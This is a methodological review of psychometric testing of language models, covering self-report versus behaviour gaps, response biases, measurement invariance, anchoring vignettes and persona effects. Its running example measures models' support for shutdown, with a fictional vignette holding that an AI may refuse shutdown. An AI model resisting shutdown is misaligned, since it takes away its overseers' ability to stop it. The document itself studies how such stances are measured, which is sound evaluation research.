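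In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras used text that the models wrote themselves. He also replaced the human questionnaires with 300 new items about how language models behave, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times, and their ratings on the direct statements formed five reliable scales. The models then answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, giving 2,500 replies. Three judge models rated all the replies for the same five qualities, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

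| Correlation across 25 models | Self-ratings and people | Self-ratings and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judges largely agreed on how the models differed, but the models' self-ratings barely matched those assessments. Claude Opus 4.6's self-ratings for guardedness were far below average, while people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-ratings were slightly below average, while people rated it well above average.

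Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this. The verbosity ratings had a reliability of 0.31, so even a perfect measure would correlate with them at only √0.31 ≈ 0.56. The observed 0.40 is about 71% of that ceiling, so self-rated verbosity may have some validity. But it hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). Correcting for unreliable measurement left the other four correlations between −0.18 and +0.26.

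Checking self-ratings only against a judge model can mislead evaluators. For responsiveness, self-ratings correlated with the judges at 0.53 but with people at only 0.18, so a check against judges alone would have made the questionnaire look valid. The difference between the correlations was significant at the 5% level, but only in a single test without a correction for multiple comparisons.

Contreras also wrote some items as scenarios with four possible actions. The scenarios covered the same behaviours as the direct statements, but the models' rankings on the two kinds of item were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Results from two closed formats can therefore differ as much as results from a questionnaire and free text do.

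The individual correlations are imprecise because they come from only 25 models, many of them related. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The 95% interval for the average correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate correlation overall but not for every scale. Twenty prompts may also have given the models too few chances to show some of the behaviours. The cause of the gap is uncertain too, because a rating prompt may make a model answer as though it were taking a survey, in which case the mismatch would come from the format and not from a general inability to describe its own behaviour.

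Neither study tested whether yes/no answers or paired choices predict replies any better than ratings do, so the results give reason to distrust ratings as forecasts of behaviour but no reason to prefer another closed format. The results also don't contradict the agreement Huang found between ratings and free text, since his models rated and answered the same dilemmas, whereas Contreras compared general self-descriptions with replies to prompts that never mentioned the behaviour in question.

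## Do two models mean the same thing by the same rating?

When Contreras correlated self-ratings across 25 models, he had to assume that a 4 from one model means the same as a 4 from another. Every ranking of models by their average rating relies on that assumption. The formula from the previous section shows how it can fail:

r = a + bθ + error

Here r is the rating, θ is the model's stance on a scale from 0 to 1, and a and b are properties of the model, not the format. The value a is the rating the model gives when its stance is 0, and b is how many points the rating rises as the stance goes from 0 to 1.

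Suppose two models rate the shutdown statement from 0 to 10, and both have a stance of 0.8. The first uses the whole scale (a = 0, b = 10) and answers 8. The second avoids the ends (a = 3.3, b = 3.3), so its ratings stay between 3.3 and 6.6, and it answers 6. An evaluator would wrongly conclude that the first model favours shutdown more. Equal ratings can also mislead, because a 6 from the first model would mean a stance of only 0.6. Repeating the question would not fix either problem, because it reduces only the error term.

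Full measurement invariance requires a, b and the amount of random error to be the same for every respondent. A weaker form, *metric invariance*, requires only b to be the same. If two models meet that condition and further training raises both their ratings by two points, their stances have changed by the same amount. Comparing the models' average ratings requires *scalar invariance*, where a and b are both the same. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that if invariance fails between people and language models, either the test is flawed or personality, if models have one at all, works differently in the two groups.

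### Checking whether respondents use a scale alike

The easiest check uses statements with opposite wording. Dorner, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, gave 50 Big Five statements to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the largest Llama 2 chat model, and compared them with 1,015,342 people who had taken the same test online. Let F be a respondent's average rating of statements that describe a trait, and R its average rating of statements that describe the opposite. On a five-point scale, they defined

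agree bias = F − (6 − R)

A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one that answers 5 to everything scores 4. People averaged close to 0, while GPT-4 scored 0.6 and the other two models 1.5. GPT-4 scored higher than 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

Asking a model to rate the opposite statement can't reveal whether it avoids the ends of the scale. If the two models above both have a stance of 0.8 on the shutdown statement, they would rate its opposite at 2 and 4. Each model's two ratings add up to 10, as they should, so both pass the check even though their ratings of the original statement, 8 and 6, aren't comparable.

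A *factor model* can detect differences in b as well. It gives each item its own a and b and estimates them from how answers to different items vary together across many respondents. Researchers fit the model to two groups twice, first letting a and b differ between the groups and then forcing them to be equal. If the second fit is clearly worse, the groups use the items differently.

A language model in its default state is a single respondent, so Dorner and colleagues had each model answer another Big Five questionnaire as 100 briefly described personas. They did not get as far as comparing groups, because the questionnaire's intended structure didn't fit any model's answers. A later version of the paper reports the fit of a structure with three sub-scales per trait. On an index where 0.95 or more is acceptable, the models scored between 0.39 and 0.61 and people scored 0.90. Once the structure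 allowed for acquiescence, the fit for the human data reached acceptable or nearly acceptable levels, but the calculation failed to produce a solution for the models' data.

*Cronbach's alpha*, the usual measure of reliability, did not reveal this. It is high when answers to the items on a scale rise and fall together, and Llama 2 reached 0.94, compared with 0.87 for people. However, these results compare personas of one model, and default models could differ from each other in other ways.

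Researchers can also test single items for *differential item functioning*, which means that respondents with the same overall level answer one item differently. For example, two models might have the same average over 20 statements about human control of AI, but one rates the statement about shutdown by operators much lower. The test would flag that item, but it wouldn't show whether the model understands "operators" differently or has a specific objection to shutdown.

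*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) informally compares people and simulated respondents in this way. It estimates, in log-odds, how hard each item is to endorse. For the items about PCs, these estimates spanned 4.05 units for the simulated respondents but only 1.86 for people, so the simulated respondents drew much sharper distinctions between the same items. The order of the items was similar for both groups (rank correlation 0.79).

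### Do yes/no answers avoid the problem?

A yes/no item has no ends to avoid, so it might seem to make models comparable. It does work for the first pair of models. If each says yes whenever its rating would be above 5, the cut-off is at a stance of

θ = (5 − a) / b

which is 0.5 for both, and both say yes to the shutdown statement. But a model with a = 1 and b = 6 has its cut-off at 0.67. Suppose this model and the first one have identical stances on a large pool of statements, normally distributed with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The first model says yes to 75% of them and the other to 33%. The yes/no format removes differences in how models use the upper and lower parts of a scale, but each model still has its own point where agreement begins.

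People also mean different things by the same word. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, give the example of asking people whether they are elderly, middle-aged, young adults or children. In a country with low life expectancy, "elderly" might start at 40, so a 45-year-old there would say yes to "Are you elderly?" while a 45-year-old in a richer country would say no.

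*Measuring the Machine* (2026) merged a ten-point scale into positive and negative categories because pilot tests on World Values Survey questions showed that models couldn't reliably spread probabilities over ten points. The paper describes this as the least distorting compromise available with the models of the time. Merging may well reduce the noise, but it doesn't move the cut-offs between ratings. The same study found that models preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important" and avoided "rather important" regardless of its meaning. If such a label sits next to the boundary between two merged categories, a preference for certain wording changes the share of positive answers.

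### How much of the difference between models is bias?

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) tested 56 models, each as a single respondent without a persona. Forty-six were open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from the Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok families.

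The models completed 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five came from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire that 20,993 people had also answered. The other 24 came from a set of questionnaires and choice tasks about risk, with data from 1,507 people. In the main test, the models answered each item in a new conversation at temperature zero and could give only valid answers.

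To separate bias from trait, Meyer and colleagues expressed the trait in points on the rating scale and fixed b at 1 for every respondent. With m as the midpoint of the scale, the two unknowns are then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

a = (F + R)/2 − m

A stronger trait raises F and lowers R, while a larger bias a raises both. If a model averages 4.0 on forward statements and 3.0 on reversed ones, its trait score is 3.5 and its bias is +0.5. It would have scored 4.0 on a questionnaire with only forward statements and 3.0 on one with only reversed statements. The agree bias of Dorner and colleagues is twice a, so their values correspond to an a of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models.

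The same reasoning gives a test for a whole group. The correlation ρ between F and R is negative if respondents differ mostly in the trait, because those with a high F then have a low R, and positive if they differ mostly in bias.

| Correlation between F and R | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |
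| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |

The last row leaves out five models that gave the same number to every item. Under the formula, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation between respondents. For neuroticism, that is 84% among models and 9% among people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81% to 90% for models and from 9% to 16% for people.

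These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one rating is bias. The share due to bias can be high partly because the models' trait scores hardly differ. For example, if the standard deviation across models were 0.1 points for the trait and 0.2 points for bias, bias would account for 80% of the variation despite being small in absolute terms.

Response style may explain more than 81% to 90%, because the formula covers only one kind. With b fixed at 1, a model that avoids the ends of the scale appears to have no bias and a trait close to the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues leave extreme and midpoint styles to future work. They also point out that their analysis counts socially desirable answers as trait, since a model that gives such answers agrees with "I keep my cool" and disagrees with "I worry about things".

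The evidence is weaker for the most capable models. The proprietary models also showed positive correlations, but there were only ten, too few to test separately. The absolute size of their bias matched that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues argue that it is fairer to compare models with the average person because averaging removes noise, and by that comparison the proprietary models look more biased than people on every trait. But averaging over people also cancels out real biases that run in opposite directions, so I find the comparison with the median person more informative. Among the open-weight models, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend wasn't significant for any trait.

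The bias went in both directions, so neither acquiescence nor the lean towards "no" that Braun reported describes models in general.

### Why consistent answers can mislead

Bias also makes a questionnaire look more reliable than it is. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On instruments with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, the average correlation was about zero. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 for the models and −0.41 for people. The pattern held in all ten versions of the prompting procedure and for small and large models.

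We would expect this from respondents who differ only in bias. If five of ten items are reversed, then after conversion the 20 pairs with the same wording direction correlate at +1 and the 25 pairs with opposite directions at −1, for an average of −0.11. If all ten items had the same direction, the average would be +1, and the questionnaire would look perfectly consistent without measuring the trait.

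Choice tasks did no better than ratings. When a model chooses between a safe and a risky lottery, always picking option B makes it look risk-seeking if B is always the risky one. Alpha fell as low as −0.52 on one of the tasks with balanced labels, which is further evidence that two-option answers are also subject to response bias. One task is hard to interpret, however, because the risky option changed position when the gamble switched between gains and losses. A model that takes more risks with losses than with gains, as people often do, could therefore appear to favour a position.

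Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale for half the items, which would be easier than writing reversed statements. Nobody seems to have tested this yet. Reversing the scale for *all* items did not solve the problem in their data.

Repeating a questionnaire doesn't separate a model's traits from its response style either. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruments to nine models five times each in Chinese and English. The profiles were so reproducible that the researchers could identify a model from its answers. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's response bias is also stable, at least within one type of instrument, so a model could be recognisable by how it uses the scale.

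Shao and colleagues found that models also differ in how often they give a valid answer. The share of items without one ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Of the scales tested, one for extraversion had the highest share, at 35.6%. When two models answer different items, their scores can differ even if both use the rating scale in the same way.

### A model that always picks the midpoint

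Response style also affects comparisons between models and people. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions 20 times and took its most common answer. For a question with K answer options, the alignment between a person and a model was

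alignment = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / K

averaged over the questions that all ten models had answered.

To find out how much response style matters, the researchers calculated alignment scores for an imaginary model that always picks the middle of the scale. On a five-point question, its score is 0.8 with anyone who answers 2 or 4 and 0.6 with anyone who answers 1 or 5. The model seems closer to people with moderate answers even though it has no position. Any difference in its alignment with two groups therefore comes from how far their answers are from the midpoint, not from which side they take.

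The imaginary model aligned better with some social groups than with others. Wightman and colleagues concluded that this couldn't explain their main results, such as the models' closer alignment with richer and better-educated people, but that it might contribute to the results for some groups. Their caution is warranted because the differences between groups are small. The gap in alignment between people who felt most and least comfortable on their household income was 0.0385, or about a fifth of a point on a five-point question.

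A preference for middle answers may distort the total scores more than the group differences. If people's answers were spread evenly over five options, always answering 3 would give an alignment of 0.76, while always answering 5 would give 0.60. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest alignment (0.745), followed by Mistral Large (0.708) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.703). The main text lists Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as tending towards the midpoint, while the appendix lists Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large. Some of these three models' lead over GPT-5.5 (0.581) could therefore reflect a preference for middle answers rather than values closer to those of Europeans.

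### Anchoring vignettes

Survey researchers have a method that can correct for differences in both a and b. King and colleagues ask respondents to rate themselves and several fictional people described in short passages called *anchoring vignettes*. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if two respondents rate them differently, the difference must come from how they use the scale.

For the shutdown item, the procedure could go as follows. The researcher writes three descriptions. Carla thinks an AI system should usually be free to refuse a shutdown, Ben thinks it should finish its current task first, and Ana thinks it should always stop at once. Each model first rates from 0 to 10 how strongly it supports shutdown on request, then rates how strongly Carla, Ben and Ana support it, in random order. The researcher discards the raw self-rating and records only its position among the other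 three:

- 1 if it is below Carla's rating, 2 if equal to it
- 3 if it is between Carla's and Ben's, 4 if equal to Ben's
- 5 if it is between Ben's and Ana's, 6 if equal to Ana's
- 7 if it is above Ana's

| | Carla | Ben | Ana | Self-rating | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 5 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Model C | 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Models A and B, the pair from the start of this section, rate themselves 8 and 6, but these ratings mean the same position, between Ben and Ana. Model C also rates itself 8, but it gives Ben an 8 too, so it supports shutdown less than model A does.

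If the formula r = a + bθ holds exactly, two vignettes are enough to remove a and b:

position = (self-rating − Carla's rating) / (Ben's rating − Carla's rating)

This puts Carla at 0, Ben at 1, models A and B at 2, and model C at 1. The seven-category version loses some detail but doesn't require equal steps between ratings. If a model gives two of the fictional people the same rating, or puts them in the wrong order, the researcher can only narrow its position to a range.

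King and colleagues tried the method in China and Mexico, asking 981 people how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Mexican respondents reported less say than the Chinese respondents, although Mexico had recently voted its ruling party out in a free election. The correction reversed the order. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated their own say below that of a fictional man who can't vote and suffers in silence. There was no independent measure to check the corrected scores against, but they fit what is known about the two political systems much better. A follow-up, *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, offers methods for choosing the vignettes and analysing the answers.

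The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each respondent uses the scale the same way to rate itself and the fictional people. *Vignette equivalence* means that all respondents interpret each description as showing the same level of the same quality, apart from random error.

No published study seems to have applied the method to language models. Response consistency is the more doubtful assumption. Developers may have trained a model to stay neutral about its own views but not about other people's. It would then rate itself 5 but still use the full scale for Ana, Ben and Carla. Vignette equivalence could fail if one model reads Ben's condition as sensible caution and another reads it as disobedience. Evaluators can partly test this assumption by checking whether all the models put Carla, Ben and Ana in the same order.

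Vignettes could also help with yes/no items. If one model says that Ben supports shutdown on request and another says he doesn't, the two models probably have different cut-offs for answering yes. Their yes rates on questions about themselves would then be a poor basis for comparing their stances.

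## What happens to ratings when the model answers as a different persona?

Two personas of one model can use a scale differently, just as two models can. Suppose a model rates the shutdown statement 5 out of 10 as its default assistant and 7 after a prompt tells it to answer as a power-plant engineer. The engineer may favour shutdown more, may use the scale differently, or may be willing to take a position where the assistant stays neutral.

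To see that all three explanations fit, let w be the share of answers in which the model takes a position, and assume that it gives the midpoint in the rest. Using a + bθ for the answers that do take a position, we get

average rating = w × (a + bθ) + (1 − w) × 5

| What the persona changes | θ | a | b | w | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 → 7 |
| Scale use | 0.7 | 1.5 → 0 | 5 → 10 | 1 | 5 → 7 |
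| Willingness to take a position | 0.7 | 0 | 10 | 0 → 1 | 5 → 7 |

In the last two rows, the model favours shutdown equally under both personas. Counting how often each rating occurs sometimes reveals a change in willingness to take a position. If the engineer takes a position in only half of its answers and gives a 9 each time, the average is still 7, but half of the ratings are 5s.

Personas can change the content of answers. In *Personality at Scale*, a 2024 workshop paper, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues had models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families answer a five-point personality questionnaire as seven personas, including a helpful assistant, a Buddhist monk and a person with depression. The interaction between persona and trait was the largest effect, accounting for 26% of the variation, compared with 11% for persona alone. The depression persona scored high on neuroticism and the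 antisocial persona low on agreeableness, which a general preference for higher or lower numbers can't explain. The personas also answered a yes/no questionnaire, but its items were different, so the study can't show whether a persona has the same effect in both formats. The study also used extreme characters. When two personas differ by only two points on one item, it is much harder to rule out that they are just using the scale differently.

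### Whom a persona compares itself with

People tend to rate themselves by comparison with others like them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues showed in 2002 that this can distort comparisons between cultures, and called it the *reference-group effect*. Experts on both cultures agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but ratings on the usual questionnaires didn't show the difference. A Japanese respondent rating how much they value group harmony probably compares themselves with other Japanese people, and a Canadian with other Canadians. When the researchers changed the comparison group, the expected difference became larger.

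A simple version of the effect is

rating = 5 + 10 × (θ − g)

where g is the average stance of the comparison group. Suppose the model's stance on shutdown is 0.7 under both personas. If the assistant compares itself with other AI assistants, whose average is also 0.7, it rates its support at 5. If the engineer's comparison group is other engineers, with an average of 0.5, the rating is 7. In the a + bθ formula, the new comparison group has changed a from −2 to 0, so this is a difference in scale use even though both personas describe themselves accurately by their own standards.

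There seems to be no direct test of the reference-group effect in language models. The effect is plausible because models learn from text in which people describe themselves by the standards of their own group. If it occurs, it should be stronger for vague items such as "I am cautious" than for items with concrete answers. For example, an evaluator could ask whether a system that is ordered to stop should do so at once, after its current task, or only when a second operator confirms the order.

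### Answering as oneself or as a typical human

If an evaluator doesn't assign a persona, the persona depends on the model. For a statement such as "I often feel dizzy", one model may answer as an AI system without a body and another as a person would. Their ratings then differ because they answered as different kinds of respondent.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, tested 50 models on 45 questionnaires about personality, emotion, values and well-being. The models saw one item at a time, under three instructions:

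- a neutral one, which didn't say who the respondent was
- one to answer as a typical human and not as an AI
- one to answer as themselves, using whatever functions in them like the human experience

Under the neutral instruction, a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the differences between models in their questionnaire scores. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaires, including ones on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty, correlated with it at more than 0.50. The models therefore differed in much the same way whatever the questionnaire was supposed to measure.

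To find out what that dimension was, the researchers compared how much the models disagreed on each item under the neutral and human instructions:

ratio = variance between models, neutral / variance between models, as a human

If an item's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 under the neutral instruction and 0.6 under the human one, the variance ratio is 4. Items about mental imagery, inner speech, empathy, persistence and appearance had some of the highest ratios. A score based on the items with ratios above 1 correlated with the main dimension at 0.86. This is a strong correlation, although some correlation is expected because both scores come from the same neutral answers.

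Three raters who didn't know the hypothesis also judged 300 of the items. A higher position on the dimension tended to go with more agreement with items about inner life and less with socially desirable items. Social desirability had the stronger association (a standardised coefficient of −0.41, against 0.23 for inner life). Together, the six properties the raters judged explained only 22% of the variation in how closely items were related to the dimension, so Plisiecki and colleagues describe willingness to claim experiences as a partial explanation. That seems right, and even a partial explanation is enough to make trait comparisons between default models doubtful.

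Models may also disagree with each other less under the human instruction because they are estimating what a typical human would say. That is close to a factual question, and models trained on similar text should answer it similarly. The instruction gives every model the same respondent to answer as, but it also changes the task from self-rating to estimation. If a model rates "I worry about things" 1 as itself and 4 as a typical human, its attitude hasn't changed, because the 4 is an estimate about people. For the same reason, an evaluator can't compare one model's self-ratings with another model's ratings as a human.

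Models from the same developer can adopt different personas. On the main dimension, where scores ran from −10.3 to 8.1, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5.

The same problem arises when comparing successive releases of a model. Suppose a developer asks each release how satisfied it is with its own situation, and the rating rises from 5 to 7. Training may have changed the attitude, the default persona or both, because the same training shapes both. The new persona might be more cheerful, or less inclined to say that it can't judge such things. The developer can learn more by having both releases answer unrelated items as the same assigned characters. If the newer model gives higher ratings there too, it probably uses the scale differently.

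### Giving every model the same persona

Two audits of simulated survey respondents suggest that assigning the same persona to all models doesn't remove the models' own response styles. Both use a 68-item survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. In the earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees and had the models answer in their place.

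Although the models were given identical profiles, they differed in how readily they agreed with statements, whichever way the statements were worded. Compared with people, agreement ranged from 0.54 standard deviations lower for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 higher for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models agreed less than people did, and all four OpenAI models reached through the company's own service agreed more. If a persona played by Claude and one played by GPT give different ratings, the difference may therefore have little to do with the personas.

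The same change of persona also affected some models' scores more than others'. When the researchers switched only the job role in each profile between manager and non-manager, scores moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the 0.46 that separates real managers from other employees. But the shift was 0.18 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.98 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini may associate management more strongly with engagement and performance, or it may use more of the scale. Gemini gave extreme answers more often than Llama, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

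The audit also varied how much the model knew about the person:

- nothing except that the respondent is a Lithuanian employee
- gender and age
- gender, age, job role and education
- a full profile, which added tenure, sector, organisation size and two ratings of recent changes at work
- the full profile and a sentence about what those changes were

Adding detail to the profile did not always bring the answers closer to the human data. On an index of similarity from 0 to 1, the models averaged about 0.52 without a profile, 0.67 with gender and age, 0.61 once role and education were added, and 0.70 with the full profile. The extra sentence made almost no difference. Rewriting the profile as a paragraph changed a typical model's score by 0.05, and the models' rankings under the two versions correlated at only 0.51. The paragraph version also left out two fields, so the wording may not be the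 only cause. Still, evaluators should treat the way they describe a persona as part of the method.

### Few extreme answers

In pilot runs for that audit, several models drifted to the middle of the scale and answered 3 out of 5. The researchers report that they didn't see this flattening without a profile, which suggests that the persona changed how the models used the scale, but they give no figures. They then told the models to use the full range and not to adjust their answers for social desirability. Because the prompt combined the two instructions, the pilot can't show whether the models had been avoiding the ends of the scale or avoiding answers that might look bad.

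Even with the instruction, the models varied their ratings less across items than people do. The standard deviation of one simulated person's answers averaged 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for a real person's.

In the later audit, *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 47 text-generating models on the same 100 profiles. The first four rows below come from this audit, and the last three come from a smaller test of six models in the earlier audit.

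| | Answers at either end of the scale | Answers at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 263 people | 27.0% | 21% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 2.4% | 33% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 45% |
| Median of 47 models | 3% | 38% |
| Six models, full profile | 4% | 37% |
| The same six, told to answer like a real, varied respondent | 10% | 32% |
| The same six, shown the answers of three real people | 4% | 38% |

Asking the models for varied answers more than doubled their share of extreme answers, but that share stayed far below the human level. Showing them real answers didn't change it. The models' compressed use of the scale also appears in items with opposite wording. The median model agreed less than people did with positively worded statements and more with reversed ones, so its answers to the two kinds were closer together. Acquiescence alone wouldn't explain this pattern.

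Moderate ratings may reflect uncertainty about the person as well as a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, because the model is given only a profile. Suppose four people share a profile and answer an item 5, 5, 2 and 2. If the model picks the answer closest to all of them on average, it answers 3 or 4, although none of the four did. The profiles in these audits contain very little information about individuals. A regression fitted to 163 other employees predicted each person's answers from the profile fields only 1.0% better than the overall answer frequencies did.

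The later audit also compared successive releases using the same items and profiles. The typical spread of answers to an item across the 100 profiles was 0.46 of the human value in the 11 newest models and 0.56 in the 36 older ones, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. As an illustration, if scale use alone caused the drop, a rating of 8 out of 10 in an older model would be about 7.5 in a newer one with the same stance, because 3 points above the midpoint of 5 would shrink to 3 × 0.46/0.56 ≈ 2.5. The spread may instead be smaller because newer models draw weaker distinctions between people.

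### How little one persona's answers vary

A persona can also change the amount of random error. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* measured this against a *Rasch model*, which gives each person a level and each item a difficulty. The gap between the two predicts how likely each answer is, and therefore how much a person's answers should vary by chance. The researchers estimated the difficulties from the self-rated digital skills of 6,245 Korean adults, who answered 14 items on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". Then gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered the same items as 1,300 personas with the population's mix of age, education, region and sex.

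For 200 of the personas, the language model answered every item three times. The variance of these repeated answers was 0.38 times what the Rasch model predicted for items about PCs and 0.34 times for items about mobile devices. For example, where the Rasch model implies a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the persona's would be about 0.36. The language model ran at temperature 1, so the sampling setting didn't suppress the variation, but the short reasoning before each answer may have narrowed it. The comparison covers only one language model, and it uses a predicted variance because the Korean respondents weren't asked the same questions twice.

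The Lithuanian data support the same conclusion for many more models. With 20 repeats for each of 30 profiles, the median reliability was 0.87, compared with 0.78 in published studies of people. But a persona's consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate. In all 31 models with repeated answers, the pooled answers of all the personas predicted a real person's answers better than the model's answers as that person did.

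Low variation can also make the effect of a persona look larger than it is. Okada and colleagues divided the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts, which gives a high value when a model's ratings shift by about the same amount for every persona, even if the shift is small. For the change of job role, this statistic was 1.78 for GPT-5.5 and 1.66 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Measured in human standard deviations, however, GPT-5.5's shift was about half the size of Gemini's (0.50 versus 0.98).

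The Korean study contains the best evidence so far that a persona's ratings can differ from people's because the model uses the scale differently. The model chose "not at all" for only 0.2% of the PC items, compared with 21.5% among people. Reversing the order of the categories raised this to just 0.4%, so a preference for certain positions in the list isn't the main reason. The researchers then added facts about each person's access to technology and use of it. For 25 personas, these included not having used the internet in the past month. People who reported the same answered "not at all" to 78% of the PC items. Answering as these personas, the model chose "not at all" for 17% and the second category, "not really", for 75%.

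This result is more informative than a low overall share of extreme answers, because the model was given a fact that usually leads people to choose the lowest category. It seems to have inferred that the persona had poor skills but chosen a milder label for them. However, the added text listed the devices a person had and didn't state that someone had no computer. The model could have inferred that some of these people knew how to use one, in which case the milder ratings would reflect a higher estimate of their skill.

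### A check that crosses persona and format

A more direct test would give every persona the same items in several formats and have each one rate the same outside targets, such as anchoring vignettes about the fictional Carla, Ben and Ana, who hold different views on shutdown. The items must make sense for every persona. An engineer can say whether AI systems should accept shutdown, but "I would accept being shut down" would mean something different for a human character than for the assistant.

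Suppose that Carla's, Ben's and Ana's support for shutdown is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The rise from 5 to 7 then comes with different results elsewhere:

| What the persona changed | Assistant's ratings of Carla, Ben and Ana | Engineer's ratings of them | Free-text answers on shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5, 9 | The engineer is more supportive |
| Scale use | 2.5, 4, 6 | 2, 5, 9 | Both are equally supportive |
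| Willingness | 2, 5, 9 | 2, 5, 9 | The assistant declines to take a side |

If the ratings of the outside targets move too, the persona has changed how the model uses the scale. In the second row, the model's own rating is halfway between Ben's and Ana's under both personas, so its position hasn't changed. If the targets' ratings stay the same and support for shutdown rises in every format, the persona has most likely changed the model's stance.

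An evaluator can't separate a model's stance from its willingness to state it just by comparing targets, because the model may stay neutral about its own views while describing Ben's freely. The evaluator also needs the free text and the counts of midpoint answers and refusals. Yes/no questions asked in both directions can also help. If the assistant leans clearly towards shutdown when it has to pick a side, it probably gave the rating of 5 to avoid the question. An even split is harder to interpret, because the model could be undecided or still avoiding taking sides.

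A single number shows how far the effect of the persona depends on the format. With all answers converted to a range from 0 to 1, it is

(engineer − assistant, in ratings) − (engineer − assistant, in free text)

Suppose a persona raises the model's ratings from 0.50 to 0.70 and its free-text scores from 0.68 to 0.70. The ratings rise by 0.18 more than the free-text scores (0.20 − 0.02), so nearly all of their increase comes from the rating format rather than a change in stance. A difference near zero supports a change in stance, unless the persona biases both formats in the same way. The evaluator should calculate this difference for many items and describe each persona in more than one way, since a single item or prompt could be unusual.

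No study of language models seems to have run this full design. Saim and Jiang came close with their 50 characters in two formats, but they didn't include outside targets. The later Lithuanian audit offers another partial version. Besides the text-generating models, it tested 14 *decision models*, which return a probability for every point on the scale and write no text. GPT-6 Luna is available in both forms and answered for the same 100 people:

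| GPT-6 Luna | Midpoint answers | Agreement above the human level (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers | 45% | 0.53 |
| Rounded average of the probabilities | 27% | 1.48 |

Both forms used the same personas, so differences in persona can't explain why the answers were less neutral and more agreeable in the second form. But the prompts were also in different languages, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė couldn't confirm that both services run the same underlying model. Across all the models they compared, changing the job role moved scores by 0.47 human standard deviations in written answers and 0.22 in the decision format. The effect of a persona may therefore depend heavily on the format, though this comparison also involves different models.

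Matched forced choices could be one of the formats, but they are weak at detecting changes that all traits share, so a small effect there wouldn't rule out a change in stance. Ratings of outside targets such as Ben can also mislead, because they will move if the two personas interpret his view differently, even when scale use hasn't changed. Describing what Ben does when an operator presses the stop button leaves less room for differing interpretations than describing what he believes.
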